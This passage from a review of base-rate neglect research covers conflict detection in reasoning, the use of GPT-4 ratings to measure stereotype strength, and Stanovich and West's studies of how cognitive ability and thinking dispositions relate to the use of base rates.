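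Jonathan Evans pointed out a simpler explanation for the differences between students. Some people may already have a habit of following stereotypes and others of following numbers, and each group may be quicker when it gives its usual answer. The students who almost always chose the stereotype would then show little delay whether or not they had noticed the conflict. Pennycook and colleagues accepted that they could not rule this out, but replied that such habits would not explain why random assignment to moderate or extreme base rates changed only the delay before stereotype answers. Their reply is a good defence of the distinction between rationalization and override, but it is still uncertain how many people miss the conflict.

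### Later tests of the extreme base-rate objection

Later experiments mostly found detection at moderate base rates as well. In *Conflict Detection in Moderate Base-Rate Tasks*, 63 Chinese undergraduates answered rapid-response problems with splits of about 70 to 30. The base rates came before the trait, so they were not fresh in students' minds when they chose, and the 18 main problems gave them little practice. Students who gave the stereotype answer were still slower and less confident on conflict problems, and they took longer to rate their confidence. Presenting the split as 700 to 300, 70 to 30 or 7 to 3 made no difference to detection.

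Another experiment from 2023 compared moderate and extreme base rates directly. It found the same three signs of detection at moderate base rates, but a larger loss of confidence at extreme ones. Together, these results are evidence against a threshold below which people notice nothing. Detection seems to weaken as base rates become milder, and long written problems may hide this weaker detection.

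Because averages can hide people who miss the conflict, Frey, Johnson and De Neys (2018) checked each person for signs of detection, combining answer times, confidence ratings and the time people took to give those ratings. Across three studies and several kinds of reasoning problem, most people showed clear signs of detection, but a subgroup consistently did not. This supported both Pennycook's view that detection can fail and De Neys's view that it usually succeeds.

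Some people appear to react to much milder base rates. In *The influence of conflict monitoring on meta-reasoning and response times*, Dujmović and Valerjev tested psychology students in Croatia with splits ranging from 85/15 to 90/10 and milder ones ranging from 55/45 to 60/40. In the first experiment, with 30 students, people slowed down before giving stereotype answers even with the milder splits, but in the second, with 51 students, the group as a whole did not.

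They then divided the second group at the median by how often each student gave the base-rate answer on conflict problems. With the milder splits, the half who gave it more often took 1,310 ms on conflict problems and 1,165 ms on no-conflict problems, and were also less confident on conflict problems. The other half showed neither effect. Dujmović and Valerjev concluded that some people are highly sensitive to conflict, and that the first experiment may have happened to include many of them. But Evans's objection also applies here, because they sorted students by preferred answer and then compared response times.

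Dujmović and Valerjev also considered two explanations for the extra time. Extreme base rates might make people notice the conflict more often, or make the stereotype answer harder to justify once they have noticed it. To separate these explanations, they removed each student's fastest answers, given when the student probably hadn't noticed the conflict. The remaining stereotype answers took 1,581 ms with the higher base rates and 1,472 ms with the milder ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. This favours the first explanation, although the method is rough and extreme base rates might still make the stereotype answer slightly harder to justify.

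By 2019 De Neys and Pennycook had enough common ground to write a review together. They agreed that people can reach some logically correct answers intuitively, and that the old division between biased intuition and correct deliberation no longer fitted the evidence. The main remaining questions were how often detection fails, for whom, and with which problems.

### How strong the stereotypes are

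Researchers had varied the base rates carefully but assumed that the stereotypes were all strong. Beucler, Purcell and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models to Estimate Belief Strength in Reasoning*, checked this assumption with OpenAI's language model GPT-4. They asked it to rate from 0 to 100 how well a trait fitted the typical member of a group, and averaged 20 ratings for each pairing. They measured stereotype strength as the natural logarithm of one group's rating divided by the other's, so a value of 0 means that the trait fits both groups equally well.

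GPT-4's ratings correlated .88 with the average ratings of 50 people from the United States and Canada. In a separate experiment, 151 people each answered 240 rapid-response problems, and the measure predicted their choices well. Beucler and colleagues then applied the measure to 88 of the 132 items from 2015, leaving out items with very general groups such as "girls" or "poor people".

All 88 stereotypes pointed in the intended direction, but their strength ranged from 0.02 to 2.17, with a mean of 0.97. The weakest item asked whether a helpful person was a consultant or an aerobics instructor, and the strongest whether a loud person was a high school coach or a librarian. Bayes' rule turns these values into the probability that the stereotype answer is correct:

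| Item | Log ratio | Likelihood ratio | Stereotype answer correct at 995 to 5 | Stereotype answer correct at 70 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 0.02 | 1.02 | 0.5% | 30% |
| Mean | 0.97 | 2.6 | 1.3% | 53% |
| Strongest | 2.17 | 8.8 | 4.2% | 79% |

The mean gives a likelihood ratio of e^0.97, or about 2.6. At base rates of 995 to 5, the odds in favour of the stereotype are 2.6 × 5/995, or about 0.013 to 1. At 70 to 30, they are 2.6 × 30/70, or about 1.13 to 1.

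Beucler and colleagues did not calculate these probabilities, which depend on the assumption that typicality ratings can stand in for likelihoods. A rating of 80 for "kind" does not mean that 80% of nannies are kind. The rating scale also limits the likelihood ratios. GPT-4's average ratings ran from 7.4 to 99.8, so no ratio could exceed about 13.5. Even that ratio would give the stereotype answer only a 6% chance of being right at base rates of 995 to 5.

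At extreme base rates, the stereotype answer is almost certainly a mistake on all 88 items. At 70 to 30, the two answers are about equally likely to be right on the average item, and the stereotype answer is clearly better on the items with the strongest stereotypes. So some students who did not slow down at moderate base rates may have had no mistake to notice. Pennycook and colleagues anticipated this problem in 2012 and labeled answers "base-rate" and "stereotypical" instead of correct and incorrect.

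The same figures make it harder to attribute the extra time to careful weighing. Someone who combined these modest stereotypes with the base rates by Bayes' rule should hesitate most at 70 to 30, where the two answers are almost equally likely for the average item, and find 995 to 5 easy. But in the 2015 experiments, people who gave the stereotype answer hesitated more at 995 to 5. They may have treated a word like "kind" as far stronger evidence than GPT-4's ratings imply, or they may have reacted to the lopsided numbers without weighing them against the stereotype.

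## Stanovich and West on who uses base rates, and the later dispute over why

In the 1990s Keith Stanovich of the University of Toronto and Richard West of James Madison University began giving large groups of students reasoning problems together with measures of ability. They wanted to know whether students who used base rates were better reasoners in general, and they thought the answer might help settle whether neglecting base rates is a mistake.

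### Why ability might show which answer is right

Scores on almost all tests of mental ability correlate positively with one another, and most of these tests have undisputed answers. For base-rate problems, however, critics had argued for years over whether Bayes' rule was the right standard. Stanovich and West (1998), in *Who uses base rates and P(D/~H)?*, reasoned that if the textbook answer to a disputed problem is correct, people with higher ability should give it more often, as they do with correct answers on other tests. If they don't, researchers may be applying the wrong standard, or people may be reading the problem in a different but reasonable way.

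Jonathan Baron objected in *Normative and prescriptive implications of individual differences* (2001) that differences between people have no bearing on normative standards, which rest on analysis, not consensus. Bayes' rule follows from the axioms of probability, so it holds even if intelligent people violate it.

That is true of the rule itself, but many critics accepted the rule and questioned whether it applied to a particular problem. The answer depends partly on how a sensible reader would understand the wording, and able readers' responses are some evidence of that. The evidence is weak, because more able students may just be better at guessing which answer the experimenter wants.

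### Who used base rates in 1998

The 1998 paper compared the base rate with another part of Bayes' rule, P(D/~H), which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is false and the denominator of the likelihood ratio. If 80% of people with a disease have a rash, and 80% of people without the disease have it too, the rash is no evidence of the disease, though it may seem to be strong evidence to someone who considers only the first figure.

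Stanovich and West asked students to imagine a patient with a red rash on the fingers who might have a disease called Digirosa. The students chose which of four percentages they needed for a diagnosis:

- people with Digirosa (the base rate)
- people without Digirosa
- people with Digirosa who have a red rash
- people without Digirosa who have a red rash, or P(D/~H)

Only 13% of students in the first experiment and 15% in the second correctly chose the base rate and both rash figures. The researchers combined the students' scores on the SAT (the American university admissions test), a vocabulary test and two sets of reasoning problems into one measure of ability.

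| | Experiment 1 (360 students) | Experiment 2 (611 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Chose P(D/~H) | 54% | 63% |
| Chose the base rate | 42% | 36% |
| Correlation between ability and use of P(D/~H) | .26 | .24 |
| Correlation between ability and use of the base rate | .09 | .02 |

Students who chose P(D/~H) had higher SAT scores in both experiments. In the first, they averaged 585 in mathematics and 537 in the verbal section, against 568 and 520 for the others. Students who chose the base rate did not score higher than the others in either experiment. Their verbal scores were 17 points lower in the first, and in the second the two groups did not differ on any measure.

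The correlations in the second experiment are not perfectly comparable, because the score for P(D/~H) combined two tasks, while the score for the base rate was a single yes-or-no choice, which is a noisier measure. But the SAT comparisons used one choice for each and showed the same contrast. The second experiment had a 93% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between those who chose the base rate and those who didn't, but only a 64% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2, so a weak link with ability remains possible.

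Ability did matter when the base rate was the only information available. In the first experiment, students read that David Maxwell had attended a party with 25 professors and 75 business executives, and estimated the probability that he was a professor. About 85% answered 25%. Their average total SAT score was 1,113, compared with 1,070 for the rest.

Students then learned that 70% of the professors and 90% of the executives belonged to the Bears Club, and that David was a member. This lowers the correct probability that he is a professor to (.70 × .25) ÷ (.70 × .25 + .90 × .75), or about 21%. But 38% of students raised their estimate, probably because 70% sounded high and they ignored the 90%. A second problem was misleading in the opposite direction. Students who changed their estimates in the wrong direction on both problems averaged 1,069 on the SAT, compared with 1,123 for those who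 changed them in the right direction on both.

Stanovich and West suspected that the first step of the party problem measured sensitivity to hints more than skill with probability, since an experimenter who supplies a single number presumably wants people to use it. In the Digirosa task, the word "diagnose" may have been a hint to concentrate on the patient's symptoms instead. Stanovich and West therefore did not conclude that Bayes' rule was the wrong standard. If it were, more able students should have avoided the base rate, but on most measures they showed no preference either way.

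### Causal and noncausal base rates

The link with ability also depends on whether the base rate suggests a cause. A car model's repair record is a causal base rate because it reflects how the cars are built, which is a reason to expect more or less trouble from the next one. The share of a city's taxis that are green is a noncausal base rate. It affects the odds that a taxi in an accident was green, but it doesn't suggest that green taxis are driven badly.

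In one causal problem, a couple choosing between a Volvo and a Saab read that experts and a large survey of owners slightly favoured the Volvo, then heard from a friend whose Volvo had been a disaster. Preferring the Volvo anyway means trusting the survey over one vivid case. Scores on a set of such problems correlated .35 with SAT scores in one sample of about 180 students and .38 in another of about 530.

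With noncausal base rates, the relationship between ability and base-rate use sometimes reversed. Stanovich and West gave students the cab problem and a problem about a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, about 51 will test positive and only one of them will be ill, so someone who tests positive has about a 2% chance of being ill. Students who answered above 90% had higher average ability than those who answered below 10%. On the cab problem, students who followed the witness had higher ability and enjoyed effortful thinking more than those who gave the Bayesian answer or relied on the base rate.

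But a low answer to the disease problem may not show Bayesian reasoning. The students who gave low answers were the least likely to trust the survey over the single case in problems like the one about the Volvo. Some may have seen "one in 1,000" and given a small number without considering anything else in the problem.

In 1999 Stanovich and West also tested whether explanation would help. If people reject the standard answer only because they haven't understood the problem, a clear argument for it should change their minds. On the cab and disease problems, reading such an argument did not move people strongly towards the Bayesian answer. The short explanations that Boissin and colleagues used years later worked much better, but their problems had base rates such as 996 to 4 and required only a choice between two groups. The cab problem requires people to combine two percentages into a third,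 which is harder to learn from a short argument.

### Seeing one version or both

Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, reported seven studies in which many well-known biases, including base-rate neglect, were uncorrelated with cognitive ability. In *What intelligence tests miss* (2014), they added that this independence holds when each person sees only one version of a problem.

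In the original lawyer and engineer experiment, each volunteer saw only one base rate and had no particular reason to think about it. Someone who sees both versions can notice that only the base rate has changed, which strongly suggests that it should affect the answer. More able students may be quicker to realize this, or may try harder to be consistent.

When each student sees only one version, no student has an individual score for base-rate neglect. An effect of ability can appear only as a wider gap between the two versions among abler students than among the rest, and a difference between gaps is hard to detect. A null result in this design is therefore weaker evidence that ability doesn't matter than a near-zero correlation between ability and individual scores would be.

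Most of the experiments by De Neys and Pennycook gave each person a mix of conflict and no-conflict problems, which makes the base rates hard to overlook. A link between ability and using base rates in those experiments therefore doesn't show that more able people would use a base rate they came across once, without a hint.

### Thinking dispositions and the Cognitive Reflection Test

Ability tests show how well people can think when asked to do their best, but not whether they usually make that effort. Researchers measure that tendency with questionnaires or with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of problems that Shane Frederick introduced in 2005. In the best-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people think of 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

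In 2008 West, Toplak and Stanovich tested 793 students on a range of biases. Open-minded thinking and enjoyment of effortful thinking predicted who avoided the biases, even after the researchers controlled for cognitive ability. Stanovich's group later gave 346 students the three-item Cognitive Reflection Test, and more than half got every item wrong. Scores correlated .42 with performance on 15 judgment and decision problems, and they still helped predict that performance after the researchers controlled for intelligence, thinking dispositions and tests of mental control.

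These results provide little evidence about base rates in particular. Only two of the 15 problems were about base rates, one causal and one similar to the disease problem, and performance on one problem was only weakly related to performance on the others. Stanovich and West reported correlations of .20 to .35 with intelligence in 2014, but these also cover many kinds of probabilistic and scientific reasoning.

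### Three ways to go wrong

Stanovich explains these uneven results by distinguishing three reasons a person might give the wrong answer. Suppose someone says that Paul, the well-spoken man from the group of 997 nurses and 3 doctors, is a doctor.

1. **Missing mindware.** Mindware is Stanovich's term for learned rules and knowledge that a person can apply. Someone who never learned that group sizes affect probabilities has nothing better to offer than the stereotype.
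2. **Failure to detect.** The person knows the rule but doesn't notice that this problem calls for it.
3. **Failure to override.** The person notices, but can't hold back the attractive answer for long enough to work out a better one.

Ability should matter most for overriding an intuitive answer, which uses working memory. Ability helps less if nothing in the problem prompts people to look for a conflict, which would explain why it was unrelated to base-rate neglect in the 2008 paper. The same paper found that more able people did better on some other tasks, including tests of denominator neglect, such as preferring a jar with 8 winning tickets out of 100 to one with 1 out of 10. In that task people can see both options, and they mainly have to resist the larger number of winning tickets.

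The explanation can fit almost any result, because a missing correlation can always be attributed to missing mindware or failed detection. Each step therefore needs its own measure. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020), in *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking*, measured mindware in a preregistered study of 1,706 people. Their tasks included base-rate neglect, and they checked whether people had access to a simple form of the rule each problem required. This knowledge helped explain performance beyond differences in reflection, while encouraging people to think slowly helped only a little, if at all.

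Pennycook and colleagues reported in 2013 that more religious people, who also tended to think less analytically, slowed down less when a description conflicted with the base rate. They concluded that such people are less likely to notice the conflict, but Evans's objection about habitual answers applies here too.

The disease problem is a harder case for the mindware explanation. In 2014 Stanovich and West used a version of it to show how missing knowledge leads people to answer 95% instead of about 2%. Missing knowledge can explain why ability doesn't help, since a clever person who was never taught the rule can't apply it. But it doesn't directly explain why students who answered above 90% were abler than those who gave low answers. Perhaps abler students reasoned more consistently from the test's accuracy, while others were more inclined to guess.

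### Do abler people have better first answers?

According to Stanovich, more able people do well mainly because they are better at correcting a wrong first answer. A rival explanation is that their first answer is more often right.

*Do Smart People Have Better Intuitions?* (Thompson, Pennycook and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 224 students at the University of Saskatchewan. Each student estimated probabilities for 24 problems with extreme base rates, under the same "beliefs" and "statistics" instructions that Pennycook and colleagues used in 2014. Half the students had to answer within five seconds of seeing the full problem and the instruction. The researchers divided the students into four groups by their combined scores for intelligence, numeracy, cognitive reflection and open-minded thinking.

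If everyone thinks of the stereotype first, all four ability groups should find it easy to answer from belief. On conflict problems, the lowest-ability group followed the belief instruction better than the statistics instruction, but the highest-ability group did the reverse. When the description and the base rate agreed, the instruction made no reliable difference. This three-way interaction had a partial eta squared of .11, so it accounted for 11% of the variation left after setting aside the other effects. The figure was .09 with the deadline and .13 without it. The effect fell to .04 when the researchers treated ability as a continuous scale instead of dividing students into groups.

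Thompson and colleagues concluded that the base-rate answer comes to mind first for abler people and interferes when they try to use the stereotype. This is less certain because students saw the parts of each problem for 15 seconds in total before the five-second limit began, so quick thinkers could have worked out both answers in advance. On conflict problems, ability also made little difference to how well students answered from belief and mostly improved their answers from statistics, as the older explanation also predicts. Because ability was measured with a combined score, it is impossible to tell whether intelligence, skill with numbers or a reflective style was responsible.

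In 2020 Matthieu Raoelison, Valerie Thompson and De Neys made a more direct comparison using the two-response procedure, with a time limit and a memory load on the first answer. Across two studies, cognitive capacity correlated .42 with giving the correct answer immediately and .13 with correcting a wrong first answer. The ablest people had fewer wrong first answers to correct, so there were fewer chances to observe them doing so. Even so, the .42 correlation under time pressure and load is hard to explain if ability helps only through slow thinking. These figures come from more than one kind of reasoning problem, so they are not estimates for base rates alone.

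The two explanations are compatible over a longer period. People who have used probability rules often enough may come to apply them without effort, in which case the intuition would be mindware that has become automatic. Abler people may have had more practice or gained more from it. Thompson and colleagues accept this possibility, and Boissin and colleagues showed that training with a few explanations can lead people to give the base-rate answer first. Thompson and colleagues also expect the advantage to disappear on harder problems, where people must compare ratios instead of noticing that 997 is almost everyone.

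### When using base rates is not better reasoning

All these comparisons treat base-rate answers as a sign of good reasoning, but people can rely on base rates too much, as some did in *When Type 2 Processing Misfires*. Thompson and colleagues suggest that some people show "stereotype neglect", following the numbers and ignoring the description. An experiment that uses only extreme base rates can't distinguish this habit from skill, but a person with the habit would do badly when the base rates are 70 to 30 and the description is strong.

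Ferreira and colleagues' experiment in Lisbon avoided this problem, because the correct answers depended on each student's own view of the description. It also separated bias, which is a consistent error in one direction, from noise, which is scatter. Suppose the right answer to three problems is 25%. Someone who answers 30%, 32% and 34% is biased but not very noisy. Someone who answers 5%, 10% and 60% is much further off each time, but the average of those answers is exactly 25%.

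More reflective students gave estimates that were closer to the Bayesian answers overall, but their remaining errors were more systematic. Less reflective students gave noisier estimates, which could be more accurate when averaged over several problems because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Researchers who compared only group averages could therefore conclude that the less reflective students were better at using base rates, even though their individual answers were usually worse.
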